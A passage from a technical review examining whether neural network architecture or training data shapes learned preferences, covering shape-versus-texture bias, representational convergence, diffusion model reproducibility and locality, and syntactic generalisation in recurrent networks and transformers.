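The paths still formed separate groups, mainly by architecture. The optimiser was the second most important factor, and the starting weights made very little difference. Some networks first learned random labels, which put them far from the others, but their paths soon joined the usual ones once they trained on the true labels. Predictions differed more between architectures on new pictures than on the training pictures, but networks with the same architecture still made similar predictions.

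This result is almost the opposite of what we would expect from Chan's sixth thesis. The experiment also compared networks that differed only in their random seed, which is a necessary control for a fair test, and found them much more alike than networks with different architectures.

However, the networks were not equally capable. Nearly all of them fitted the training pictures, but the typical vision transformer got 32.7% of new pictures wrong, compared with 11.7% for ConvMixer, one of the convolutional designs. A dataset of this size is far too small for a vision transformer to learn what a convolutional network already has built in. Architecture strongly affected how the networks generalised from limited data, but according to the argument in the 2024 defence of shard theory, much of this effect would be due to capability.

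Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2024), in *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, reduced this problem by choosing networks with nearly equal accuracy. They compared a ConvNeXt with a vision transformer. Both had about 88 million weights, were trained on labelled photographs and scored 85.5% on ImageNet. They also compared two networks trained with CLIP, a method that trains a network to match pictures with captions. Those two scored 66.3% and 67.0% on ImageNet without being trained on it.

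They then looked at 16 features that can make a picture difficult, such as an unusual pose or an object that hides part of another. For each feature, they divided the network's error rate on pictures with that feature by its error rate on all pictures. A network that is wrong about 15% of all pictures and 30% of those with a partly hidden object has a ratio of 2 for that feature. Within each training method, the ConvNeXt and the transformer had similar ratios for most features. The ratios differed much more between the two training methods.

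These are probably the fairest available comparisons of the two designs in Chan's example. But Vishniakov and colleagues used networks that others had already trained, so they could not ensure that both had seen exactly the same examples, and they had no repeated runs with different seeds.

### A cat with an elephant's skin

The difficult pictures in that study still had right answers, so they could not reveal a preference between shape and texture. In ordinary photographs, an animal shaped like a cat nearly always has a cat's fur, so a network can learn to recognise cats by either one.

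*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) used a cue-conflict test to separate shape from texture. With a program that transfers the style of one picture to another, the researchers made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of a different one, such as the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant. People and four convolutional networks assigned each picture to one of 16 categories, such as cat, elephant, bottle or chair. The researchers told the people that there was no right or wrong answer.

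The table gives the percentage of shape choices among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture.

| | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9 | 4.1 |
| AlexNet | 42.9 | 57.1 |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2 | 68.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1 | 77.9 |
| VGG-16 | 17.2 | 82.8 |

People nearly always classified by shape, while all four networks classified by texture more often than not. All four could recognise the original objects and textures separately, so an inability to recognise either one does not explain their choices. Those choices are the closest thing to a measured preference in image classification.

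The networks also differed from one another, with shape choices ranging from 17.2% to 42.9%, although all of them were trained on ImageNet. Their training was not identical, so architecture may not explain the whole range.

### What changes the preference

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that using texture helps networks classify ImageNet photographs. They had some evidence from BagNets, modified ResNet-50s that can use only small pieces of a picture. A BagNet limited to pieces of 9 × 9 pixels still had the right label among its five best guesses for 70% of the photographs, so local detail is enough to do fairly well on ImageNet.

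They made Stylized-ImageNet by giving every ImageNet photograph the style of a randomly chosen painting. This mostly preserved shapes, but texture no longer indicated the label, and the same BagNet's score fell to 10%. A normal ResNet-50 trained on these pictures then classified images by shape 81% of the time on the cue-conflict test, compared with 22% after training on ordinary ImageNet. With the architecture unchanged, the new training data raised this share by 59 percentage points, more than twice the range among the four original networks.

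The comparison that showed this large effect of data did not vary the architecture, so it does not by itself support the architecture claim. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reported that architecture had a real but small effect, and that data augmentation, which means altering the training pictures at random, had a much larger one. Networks often train on small random crops of a photograph, which can cut off an object's outline. Using larger crops and adding blur, noise and colour changes produced networks that chose shape more often than texture.

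Vishniakov and colleagues tested their matched networks on the cue-conflict pictures. The vision transformer chose shape more often than the ConvNeXt under both training methods. The researchers suggest this is because convolution combines nearby pixels, which favours local features such as texture. Training with captions raised the share of shape choices by 7 percentage points for one design and 12 for the other, leaving only a marginal gap between the two. Even the caption-trained transformer chose shape in only 46.4% of cases. Another group's vision transformer, with 22 billion weights, reached 87%.

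On balance, these results suggest that architecture affects the preference between shape and texture, but less than data and training method do. The gap between the two designs also seems to shrink with broader training data, as in the work on abstract rules such as ABA and ABB. A defender of the architecture claim could reasonably say that the two designs still behave in qualitatively similar ways, especially since both differ from people far more than from each other.

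### A challenge to the cue-conflict test

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argued that the cue-conflict pictures favoured texture from the start. They raised several objections:

- The added textures carried colours and pieces of outline as well, so a "texture" choice was not always based on texture alone.
- The texture covered the background as well as the object, which gave it more space in the picture than the shape.
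- People answered by clicking on small icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have encouraged them to think about shape.

They also objected to forcing a choice between two cues, because the network may choose the more noticeable cue rather than the one it normally depends on. They proposed removing one cue at a time and measuring how much accuracy remains. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A 3 × 3 grid mainly destroys the overall outline, while a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up parts such as ears and wheels. To weaken texture, they used a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges fairly sharp.

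The table gives the accuracy that remained, as a percentage of accuracy on the unaltered pictures.

| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Smoothed texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 |
| ResNet-50 with modern training | | 62 | |
| ConvNeXtV2 | | 65 | |
| People | | 76 | |

Burgert and colleagues concluded that older convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape, not on texture. The conclusion is less secure than the title suggests, because their alterations removed more of the shape than of the texture. By their own measures, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. A network that depended heavily on texture could therefore have done fairly well on the smoothed pictures.

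The disagreement is also partly about what "texture" means. Geirhos and colleagues counted a surface covered with many small bottles as a texture, although each bottle has a shape. Both groups found that an ordinary ResNet-50 depends mostly on small-scale detail and can classify images without much of the overall outline.

The new method measures how much a network depends on a cue, not which cue it prefers. The boy who walks to school past the bakery might keep to his route if the bakery closed or if his friend moved away. That would show that he doesn't depend on either one, but not which he would choose if they were on different roads. The cue-conflict test measures preference, so it is more relevant to the question of values, even though its pictures have flaws.

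The two ResNet-50s provide the most useful evidence on the architecture claim. Better training raised the remaining accuracy after the 6 × 6 shuffle from 28% to 62%, almost as high as that of the newer ConvNeXtV2. In an earlier comparison between an old convolutional network and a new transformer, this effect of training could easily have looked like an effect of architecture. But ConvMixer and the EfficientNet and MobileNet variants still depended strongly on local shape, so architecture may still have some effect.

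### Mistakes and judgements compared with people's

Another way to compare networks is to ask whether they make the same mistakes, beyond the overlap that their accuracy alone would produce. If two networks are each right about 80% of the pictures, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right about 64% and both wrong about 4%. They will therefore agree on whether a picture is easy or hard 68% of the time. The usual measure is

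κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

If the two networks actually agree on 84% of the pictures, κ is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. A value of 0 means their mistakes overlap no more than they would by chance, and 1 means they make mistakes on exactly the same pictures.

In 2020, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann applied this measure to people and convolutional networks. Different networks shared many of their mistakes, but the overlap between networks and people was only slightly above chance. A 2021 follow-up by Geirhos and colleagues included vision transformers and found that most networks still shared many of their mistakes. Networks trained on far more pictures often made mistakes closer to people's.

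In *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (2023), Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues compared how people and neural networks judge the similarity of pictures. People saw three pictures and picked the odd one out. For each network, the researchers found the two pictures with the most similar internal representations and counted the third as the network's choice. Across many networks, architecture and size had almost no effect on how often the network's choice matched the person's. The training data and the training objective, which is the quantity a network is trained to improve, mattered much more.

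This supports the architecture claim. Picking the odd one out of three things is also a little closer to expressing values than labelling is, because there is often no single right answer, but a judgement of similarity is still not a preference.

### Networks and the visual cortex

Neuroscientists also compare networks with the brain. They show the same pictures to a network and to people in a scanner. For each part of the visual cortex, they use some of the pictures to find the weighted sum of the network's activations that best matches the brain's response, then test how well that sum predicts the response to the remaining pictures.

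In 2024, Colin Conwell and colleagues studied 224 networks, comparing pairs or groups that differed in only one respect, such as architecture, training objective or training pictures. *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (2026) reports that, in their study, convolutional networks and vision transformers trained under matched conditions predicted brain responses about equally well, and that the training objective and pictures had more influence than architecture. Conwell and colleagues themselves emphasised the pictures most.

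A 2025 study by Atlas Kazemian, Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner, *Convolutional Architectures Are Cortex-Aligned de Novo*, seems to support the opposite conclusion. They tested untrained networks with random weights. Convolutional networks could predict many responses in the visual cortex of monkeys and people if they had enough features and combined information over larger and larger areas of the image. Adding features helped other architectures, including transformers, much less. Because the networks were untrained, most of their resemblance to the visual cortex must have come from their design.

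The two findings are compatible. Before training, a convolutional network is more similar to the visual cortex than a transformer is, but training on many photographs can make a transformer about as similar. The convolutional design would then have the greatest advantage when there is little or no training, as it did in the experiments on small datasets.

Predicting brain responses well is also fairly weak evidence that a network resembles the brain. The weighted sum can ignore most of what a network represents and use only the parts that match the brain. Conwell and colleagues noted that networks with clearly different representations could predict the brain equally well, and suggested that the standard methods may be too flexible. None of these studies measured the brain's reward circuits, which are more directly relevant to values than the visual cortex.

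### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024, Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed that networks become more alike as they become more capable, approaching the same statistical model of the world whatever their architecture and type of data. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis because they compared pictures and text to the shadows of real objects that the prisoners in Plato's story see on the wall of a cave.

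They gave several reasons to expect this. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, so training a network on more tasks leaves it fewer options. Larger networks are more likely to be able to express a good representation that other networks have found. And networks tend to learn simple solutions, which narrows the options further.

Their main measure compares nearest neighbours. For each picture, a researcher lists the k other pictures that a network represents most similarly, does the same for a second network, and counts how many appear in both lists. For N pictures, the score is

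(1/N) Σᵢ |Aᵢ ∩ Bᵢ| / k,

where Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the two lists for picture i. Suppose that k is 3, and that the first network's nearest neighbours for a photograph of a husky are a wolf, a malamute and a fox. If the second network's are a wolf, a malamute and a collie, the score for that photograph is 2/3.

Huh and colleagues found that image networks that did well on a wider range of tasks had more similar representations. When they compared pictures with their captions, they found that better language models were also more similar to image networks. But the highest score between language and image models was only about 0.16, meaning that fewer than two of every ten neighbours matched. Chance would give about 0.01 for lists of ten neighbours from 1,000 other pictures. They left open whether 0.16 indicates strong agreement obscured by noise or a weak resemblance with major differences left to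 explain.

In 2026, Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić argued that some of the reported convergence comes from the way similarity is measured. Larger networks can score higher just because they are larger. When they corrected for this, the convergence in measures that compare whole representations mostly disappeared. Different networks still tended to give an input the same nearest neighbours, but not the same distances to them. This supports a narrower version of the hypothesis, in which capable networks represent the same things as similar but may arrange them differently overall.

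A result on photographs of galaxies suggests that networks can also agree because one was trained to copy the other. *The Platonic Universe* (2025) compared the small DINOv3 vision transformers, which had learned to reproduce the outputs of the family's 7-billion-weight model, with that teacher and with unrelated models. In one set of images, the neighbour score with the teacher rose from 27.8 out of 100 for the smallest student to 40.5 for the largest, while the average score with the other models fell from 23.0 to 16.0. A larger network can therefore be more like its teacher without being more like networks in general. For most other models in the study, better performance went with greater similarity to the rest.

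Similarity also depends on which pictures the researcher uses. *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (de Paolis, Baroni and colleagues, 2026) compared three vision transformers with VGG-19, a convolutional network, using another measure based on neighbours. All four networks represented photographs of objects in largely similar ways. For artificial textures, the transformers' representations still resembled one another, but VGG-19's differed from them. The transformers' representations also matched 51 people's judgements of textures better than VGG-19's did.

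The researchers suggest that architecture may be responsible, but this comparison can't establish that. It includes only one convolutional network, whose design dates from 2014, and the four networks had different training objectives. The researchers describe ImageNet as the networks' common training data, but OpenAI trained one of the transformers, CLIP, on 400 million captioned pictures from the web. The comparison more reliably shows that networks can agree about familiar objects and disagree about stranger pictures, as the ResNet-50s did in the work of Hacohen and colleagues.

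### Same representation, opposite choice

Even if two networks' representations agreed perfectly, their preferences could differ, because the last step of each network, which turns its representation into a choice, could work differently.

Suppose two networks represent every picture by the same two numbers, shape and texture. Shape is 1 for a cat's shape and −1 for an elephant's, and texture is 1 for a cat's texture and −1 for an elephant's. Each network answers "cat" if its weighted sum of the two numbers is positive. The first network calculates 0.8 × shape + 0.2 × texture, and the second calculates 0.2 × shape + 0.8 × texture.

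| Picture | Representation in both networks | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | (1, 1) | 1, cat | 1, cat |
| Ordinary elephant | (−1, −1) | −1, elephant | −1, elephant |
| Cat with an elephant's skin | (1, −1) | 0.6, cat | −0.6, elephant |

If the training data contains only ordinary animals, both networks fit it perfectly and with equal confidence. Their neighbour score is also perfect, because they represent every picture the same way. They still make opposite choices about the cat with an elephant's skin.

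Burgert and colleagues cite earlier work that found something similar in real networks. The deeper layers of convolutional networks contained information about shape, the cue that people rely on, but the networks often used another cue to choose a label.

Similarly, two systems can represent an outcome in the same way but value it differently. A shared representation does make it less likely that one system will do harm because it fails to recognise harm that the other would recognise. It would also help researchers describe both systems' preferences in the same terms.

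## Image generators built on different architectures

In his June 2023 blog post *The “it” in AI models is the dataset*, OpenAI engineer James Betker wrote that he had trained many generative models, which produce new pictures or text instead of labelling existing ones, and was struck by how similar the results were. He said that large enough convolutional and transformer image generators produce the same images after enough training on the same dataset. He concluded that architecture, optimiser and settings do not determine a model's behaviour: "It's determined by your dataset, nothing else." This is a stronger claim than the one Chan reported, and the post contains no measurements.

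Betker later qualified the claim on Hacker News. "Of course architecture matters", he wrote, likening a convolutional network and a transformer to two children from the same household, one of whom has a severe disability. He explained that he had meant two networks with the same basic components, both large enough and trained for long enough. By "behaviour" he had meant their typical responses. This is a big concession, because the post's example compared a convolutional generator with a transformer, as did Chan's.

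Betker also said he would bet on the outcome of an experiment with two pairs of models. The first pair, a transformer and a Mamba model (a newer design that reads text in order and keeps a running summary), would be trained on the same text until they did equally well on a standard knowledge test. The second pair, both transformers, would be trained to that same score on different text. He expected the first pair to give nearly identical average responses and the second pair to differ a lot. Another commenter called this close to circular, since it assumes that the models are equally good. That objection isn't quite fair, because two models with the same test score can still write very differently. Betker did not report having run the experiment.

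### From noise to a picture

Most of the evidence on his claim about images comes from diffusion models. During training, a program adds random noise to photographs, sometimes a trace and sometimes so much that nothing of the photograph remains visible. The network learns to estimate the clean photograph from the noisy one. To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise, moves it a little towards the network's estimate, and repeats this many times while the noise level falls. In one common version, each step is

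z′ = D + (t′/t)(z − D),

where z is the current value of a pixel, D is the network's estimate of its clean value, t is the noise level and t′ is the next, lower level. If a pixel is at 6, the estimate is 1 and the noise level falls from 10 to 8, the pixel moves to 1 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.

This rule adds no randomness after the starting noise, so that noise determines the picture a given network makes. If two networks start from the same noise and use the same steps, any difference between their pictures must come from the networks.

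### Twenty models and the same noise

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, compared 20 diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Two were transformers. The other 18 were U-Nets, mainly convolutional networks that shrink a picture in stages, which brings distant parts closer together, and then enlarge it again. The models also differed in how they were trained, how they added noise and how they removed it step by step to produce a clean picture.

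The researchers compared pictures using a network designed to detect copied images. It turns each picture into a list of numbers, and the similarity of two pictures is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 if the lists point in the same direction. Two pictures match if their similarity is above 0.6. The reproducibility score of two models is the share of 10,000 starting noises from which they generate matching pictures.

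In a group of seven models that included one of the transformers, the least similar pair scored 0.7. Across all 20 models, every pair scored above 0.6. This much agreement is striking because each model could have produced many different pictures from the same noise, and it supports the main part of Betker's claim.

Architecture still had some effect, because models with similar architectures tended to have higher scores. None of the 20 models was a repeat of another with a new seed, so it is hard to say how much of the remaining disagreement was due to chance. The closest control is a model that Zhang and colleagues trained on 50,000 pictures generated by another model of the same architecture. The two scored 0.80, so even models with the same architecture can fail to match on a fifth of the noises.

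The U-Nets also contained attention layers, so this comparison is closer to the kind Betker said he had meant, between networks that share their basic components, than to Chan's example.

How closely the models agreed depended on the amount of training data. With few photographs, they agreed because they had all memorised the photographs and reproduced the same one from the same noise. With more photographs the agreement weakened, but it returned once there were too many to memorise and the models were producing pictures that were not in the training data. Larger networks needed more photographs to reach this point. *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood, 2026) reports that other researchers have found near-identical pictures from models trained on subsets of a dataset with no photographs in common, such as separate halves. Two networks can therefore agree without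 having seen any of the same examples, as long as the examples are of the same kind.

Zhang and colleagues also tested two other types of image generator: generative adversarial networks, which learn to make pictures that a second network can't distinguish from real ones, and variational autoencoders, which learn to compress pictures and restore them. Different models of these types, however, seldom turned the same noise into the same picture. Zhang and colleagues took this as a sign that the models had not learned the data well, but there is another possible reason. The range of pictures a diffusion model has learned also determines which picture it makes from each sample of noise. An adversarial network can pair noise with pictures in any way, so two such networks could produce the same range of pictures but make different pictures from the same noise.

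### Filling in a missing part

The agreement between architectures became much weaker when Zhang and colleagues tested the models on inpainting, which means filling in the missing part of a picture. They used five U-Nets and two transformers trained only on ordinary generation, and changed the generation steps so that each new picture would fit the visible part. The U-Nets still agreed with one another, as did the transformers, but the agreement scores between a U-Net and a transformer were notably lower.

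The researchers suggested two possible reasons. Their inpainting method depends on how a network's estimate would change if its input changed slightly, and two networks can give similar estimates but differ in this. The half-finished pictures may also be unlike anything in the training data. In either case, the different architectures produced similar results on the task they were trained for and different results on a new one, which makes this result more relevant to values than the high scores on ordinary generation. But this was one experiment with small pictures, and the researchers did not establish which explanation is right.

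### Why a perfect network would only copy

It is surprising that diffusion models invent anything. For a fixed set of training photographs, there is an exact formula for the estimate that makes the training error as small as possible:

D = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, where wᵢ is proportional to exp(−‖z − xᵢ‖² / 2t²).

Here the xᵢ are the training photographs, z is now the whole noisy picture, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. The estimate is an average of the photographs, each weighted by how likely it is to be the one under the noise. Once the picture moves slightly closer to one photograph, that photograph's weight grows and pulls the picture closer still, until the picture is an exact copy of it.

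A network that did its training task perfectly would therefore never produce a new picture. When a real network produces one, it is following some other rule, which its inductive bias selected. In the two-weight networks trained on a single point, the bias selected between rules that fit the data equally well. Here the bias is stronger, because it selects a rule that fits the training data less well than copying the training pictures would.

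Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, argued that two features of convolutional wiring explain what the networks do instead:

1. Each part of the network's output depends only on a window of nearby pixels. This is locality. The network must therefore estimate each pixel from its own window, and distant parts of a picture can end up following different training photographs.
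2. The same filters apply everywhere, so a pixel's estimate does not depend on where the pixel is. A patch in one corner can therefore come to resemble a patch from the middle of a training photograph.

Without locality, a position-independent network could produce only shifted copies of whole photographs. Adding locality lets it combine patches from many photographs into an enormous number of new pictures.

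Position independence is usually incomplete because engineers surround the picture with zeros so that the filters can work at its edges. Any zeros in a window show how close it is to the edge, and patches at the edge of a generated image come only from the edges of training photographs.

Kamb and Ganguli's simplest example has two training pictures, one all black and one all white. If black is −1 and white is 1, the best estimate for a pixel is tanh(S/t²), where S is the sum of the noisy values the network can use, t is the noise level, and tanh maps any number to one between −1 and 1. If the noise level is 3 and all the values in the picture add up to 18, a network that uses the whole picture estimates tanh(2) ≈ 0.96 for every pixel, and the picture turns white. A network with windows of 3 × 3 pixels uses nine values for each estimate. If they add up to 4.5 in one place and −4.5 in another,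 its estimates are about 0.46 and −0.46, so the first place starts to turn white and the second black. The finished picture is a patchwork in which every pixel has the majority colour of the 3 × 3 square around it.

### How well the patchwork theory fits

Kamb and Ganguli worked out the best possible estimates under these restrictions, which gave them a generator that needs no training. They compared its pictures with those that trained convolutional networks without attention produced from the same noise. The table gives the median r², which is 1 when the two pictures match exactly.

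| Training pictures | ResNet | U-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Faces (CelebA) | 0.96 | 0.90 |

The theory predicts individual pictures impressively well, including some of the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. In the last stages of generation the windows are less than about five pixels wide, so whether one part of the picture turns into a leg doesn't depend on how many legs there are elsewhere. *Towards Understanding Text Hallucination of Diffusion Models via Local Generation Bias* gives a similar explanation for generated signs and labels in which each letter is correct but the words are nonsense.

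Architecture clearly affected the faces. The U-Net's figure of 0.90 comes from a version of the theory without position independence, in which a patch can only come from the same place in a training picture. The U-Net can use the whole picture, so it can determine where each pixel is. The ResNet can use a window at most 17 pixels wide in a 32-pixel-wide picture, so it can't determine this near the middle. From the same noise, the U-Net produced more orderly faces than the ResNet. But the U-Net did not seem to use pixel position on the other three datasets, probably because eyes and mouths are always in about the same place in CelebA, while few things in the other pictures have a regular place.

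The theory fits less well when a network has attention, which is not limited to nearby pixels. For a U-Net with attention layers trained on CIFAR-10, the median r² was about 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the formula that only copies. The network often seemed to turn the patchwork that the theory predicted into a recognisable object, for example by separating the object from a smoother background. Many of its pictures still showed the patchwork, but the theory does not explain what attention adds.

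### Locality without convolution

In *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) agreed that locality lets the models invent pictures, but argued that it comes from the training photographs and not from convolution. Nearby pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values, so they help in estimating one another. Any network that learns to remove noise should learn this.

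The argument is easiest to follow for a linear estimator, which has a separate weight for every pair of pixels and no built-in idea of which pixels are close together. If the pixel values average zero, its best weights are

W = C(C + t²I)⁻¹,

where C records how strongly each pair of pixels varies together and I is the identity matrix. Take two neighbouring pixels with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and a distant third pixel that is unrelated to them. At a noise level of 1, the best estimate of the first pixel gives its own noisy value a weight of 0.40, its neighbour's a weight of 0.24 and the distant pixel's a weight of 0. At a noise level of 0.1, the first two weights are 0.97 and 0.02. The estimator has become local because of the data alone, and its window shrinks as the noise falls, just as the windows in trained networks do.

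Lukoianov and colleagues measured how much each input pixel affected a model's estimate for a pixel in the centre. A U-Net, a diffusion transformer and a linear estimator had almost identical patterns when they trained on the same pictures. With varied photographs, the important pixels formed a compact, roughly round patch, but with aligned portraits they formed the outline of a face. The researchers then altered a dataset so that pixels along a W shape varied together, and a model trained on it learned to rely on pixels in that shape.

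They also built an untrained generator that takes its windows from these correlations, and it matched a trained U-Net better than earlier formulas of this kind did. They concluded that architecture affects picture quality but mainly serves to capture patterns already in the data.

Part of Kamb and Ganguli's own method supports this reply. Their theory does not predict how wide the windows are, so they measured the width in trained networks. Their U-Net relied on only a few pixels near the end of generation, even though its architecture let it use the whole picture at every stage.

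Correlations between pixels can't be the whole explanation either. A linear estimator is too simple to memorise photographs, but Zhang and colleagues found that large networks do memorise them when trained on only a few. The pixels in those photographs are correlated too, yet the networks still copy them.

### Separating wiring from data

An experiment that separates the two explanations has to vary the wiring and the pictures independently. The explanations make different predictions in two cases:

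| Training | If locality comes from convolution | If locality comes from the pictures |
|---|---|---|
| A transformer on ordinary photographs | It uses distant pixels freely | It relies mostly on nearby pixels |
| A convolutional network with wide windows on pictures whose distant pixels vary together | It relies mostly on nearby pixels | It learns to use the distant ones |

The results of Lukoianov and colleagues favour the training pictures as the explanation in the first case, and the W suggests the same for the second. But these results show which pixels a network uses, and two networks that use the same pixels could still produce different pictures.

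*Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (2026) reports simple experiments in which networks with different architectures were trained on the same dataset. Some produced copies of training pictures while others did not, a difference that the statistics of the data can't explain. The paper concludes that locality alone can't explain it either, and proves that a very small change of architecture can greatly alter the range of pictures a model produces. This contradicts Betker's original wording, but it does not show that small changes usually matter in large models.

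Transformers provide similar evidence. *On Inductive Biases That Enable Generalization in Diffusion Transformers* reports that in diffusion transformers that generalise well, the early layers attend mostly to nearby parts of the picture. Transformers can thus learn locality without convolution. But forcing some layers to attend only to nearby parts made the models generalise better, so they had evidently learned less locality from the data than would have been useful.

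Other work from 2026 compares how well the two formulas predict a trained network. Niedoba and colleagues adjusted the windows in several such formulas to match a U-Net more closely. The adjustment helped most where the windows started as plain squares, and they suggest that windows derived from data were already closer to the best possible ones. This supports the idea that the windows' shape comes from the pictures. However, the U-Net has attention layers, and Kamb and Ganguli designed their theory for networks without them.

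Some researchers build on one side of the debate. *Sparsely Supervised Diffusion* (2026) takes as established that locality comes mainly from the data, while *Information Spreading in Diffusion Models from Effective Field Theory* (2026) starts from Kamb and Ganguli's account and calls it, in a sense, an exact solution.

The 2026 work has therefore weakened both explanations in their pure form, but it did not include the full experiment. That experiment would train purely convolutional networks, U-Nets with attention and transformers on both ordinary and altered pictures, with several seeds of each, and compare what they produce from the same noise. The ResNet's results would need careful interpretation, because it could not learn a W wider than its 17-pixel windows. This is a limit on capability, which the 2024 defence of shard theory excludes from the architecture claim.

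## When training leaves the rule open: grammar, game goals and chance

Training on ordinary photographs leaves some rules open, such as whether to go by shape or texture. In other experiments, researchers deliberately train networks on data that fit two rules, then test them on cases where the rules disagree.

Researchers often use English questions as an example. A speaker turns "The dog who doesn't bark does bite" into "Does the dog who doesn't bark bite?" by moving the main clause's auxiliary (a helping verb such as "does") to the front. This rule depends on the structure of the sentence. A simpler rule is to move whichever auxiliary comes first, which depends only on word order and gives the ungrammatical "Doesn't the dog who bark does bite?"

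Many sentences don't show which rule a speaker follows. Both rules turn "The dog does bite the man who doesn't run" into "Does the dog bite the man who doesn't run?" If a network sees only questions like this one, its answers where the two rules give different results have to come from its inductive bias, from chance or from something else in its training.

### Recurrent networks and tree networks

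McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, trained more than 3,500 small networks on tasks of this kind. In half of the examples the network made a question, and in the other half it copied a statement. Statements like "The dog who doesn't bark does bite" were only ever copied, so the network never saw the matching questions.

A second task was to change sentences from the past tense to the present. "The dog near the trees slept" should become "The dog near the trees sleeps", because the verb agrees with its subject. A network that makes the verb agree with the nearest noun would write "sleep". In training, the subject and the nearest noun were always either both singular or both plural.

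Most of the networks were recurrent, so they processed a sentence one word at a time and kept a running summary. McCoy and colleagues used simple recurrent units, GRUs and LSTMs. Some networks also had attention, which gave them access to earlier words while they produced the answer. Content attention selects words based on what they are, while location attention selects positions regardless of which words are there. The tree networks instead combined words into phrases and phrases into sentences, following a grammar diagram that the researchers supplied.

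The table gives the percentage of test sentences on which a typical network followed the structural rule. Each figure is the median of 100 runs with different seeds.

| Network | Questions | Tense |
|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent, content attention | 64 | 0 |
| GRU, location attention | 78 | 0 |
| GRU, content attention | 17 | 0 |
| LSTM, content attention | 1 | 0 |
| Tree network, correct diagrams | 99 | 94 |
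| Tree network, wrong diagrams | 5 | 7 |
| GRU without attention, correct diagrams written as brackets | 35 | 0 |

Two recurrent designs preferred the structural rule for questions, but only the tree network with correct diagrams preferred it on both tasks. The diagrams gave that network extra information. The GRU in the last row received the same information through brackets in its text, which raised its use of the structural rule for questions from 1% to 35%, but it still mostly followed word order. The diagrams produced a preference for structure only when they determined the order in which the network combined the words.

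GRUs and tree networks can both learn either rule, so these choices were not due to inability. When McCoy and colleagues trained them on data that clearly supported one rule, both designs learned that rule. With this training, both produced the right first word every time when forming questions.

The cleanest comparison is between the simple recurrent network and the LSTM, both with content attention. Both were trained on the same data, and the typical network of each design made no mistakes on familiar kinds of sentence. The simple recurrent networks used the structural rule between 17% and 90% of the time, depending on the random seed. The median LSTM used it only 1% of the time, so at least half of the LSTMs used it less often than any of the simple recurrent networks. Differences in seed alone are very unlikely to separate two designs so sharply, so this is clear evidence against the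 architecture claim for small networks.

McCoy and colleagues traced part of the difference to a small component. The GRU keeps the numbers in its running summary between −1 and 1, while some of the LSTM's can grow without limit, which makes it easier for the LSTM to count words and so to follow word order. Limiting those numbers in an LSTM with location attention raised its use of the structural rule for questions from 5% to 43%. Removing the limit from the matching GRU lowered its use of the rule from 78% to 54%.

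### Longer training and a different objective

McCoy and colleagues concluded that people's preference for structure may require structure in the learner. *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) seemed to support this, reporting that transformers also had a strong preference for word order.

But the earlier researchers may have stopped training too soon. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) kept training ordinary transformers long after the models had stopped improving on familiar sentences. When others would have stopped, the transformers followed the structural rule on fewer than half of the test sentences. With much longer training, the average rose to around 80%, and several runs came close to 100%.

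Murty and colleagues trained ten networks at each of five depths, from two layers to ten. Most networks of intermediate depth learned the structural rule, but the shallowest and deepest rarely or never did. Depth is part of the architecture, so architecture still affected the result. However, adding layers did not consistently make the structural rule more likely, which counts somewhat against the expectation that such differences disappear once networks are "sufficiently large".

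The training objective mattered even more. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) noted that Murty's transformers had learned to predict every word, including those of the original statement, while most earlier networks had trained only on producing the answer. They compared five objectives on up to five tasks, with five seeds each, and only predicting every word led consistently to the structural rule. Networks trained this way averaged about 75% on English questions, and some runs reached 100%.

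The closest alternative trained the same kind of transformer on the same sentences, but did not count errors on the words of the statement. Its best average on questions was 60% across a wide range of depths and widths. A network that must predict whole statements probably benefits from learning how they are built, and can then use that knowledge to form questions.

Ahuja and colleagues also trained a GRU with both objectives. It learned the structural rule for questions when it predicted every word, but not when it trained only on the answer. Changing the objective therefore shifted the preferences of the GRU and the transformer in the same direction. This is some of the best support for the architecture claim in the work on grammar, though it covers only one of the tasks.

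A single network can contain both the structural rule and the word-order rule. Ahuja and colleagues took a transformer that followed the structural rule on 30% of test sentences and switched off some of its attention heads. It followed the structural rule every time with one set of heads left on and never with another, although it still handled familiar sentences perfectly with the second set. Both sets remained in the network for most of its training. But when the researchers added 10,000 examples that fitted only the structural rule to the original 100,000, they could no longer find any set of heads that followed word order.

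### What the other half of the data teaches

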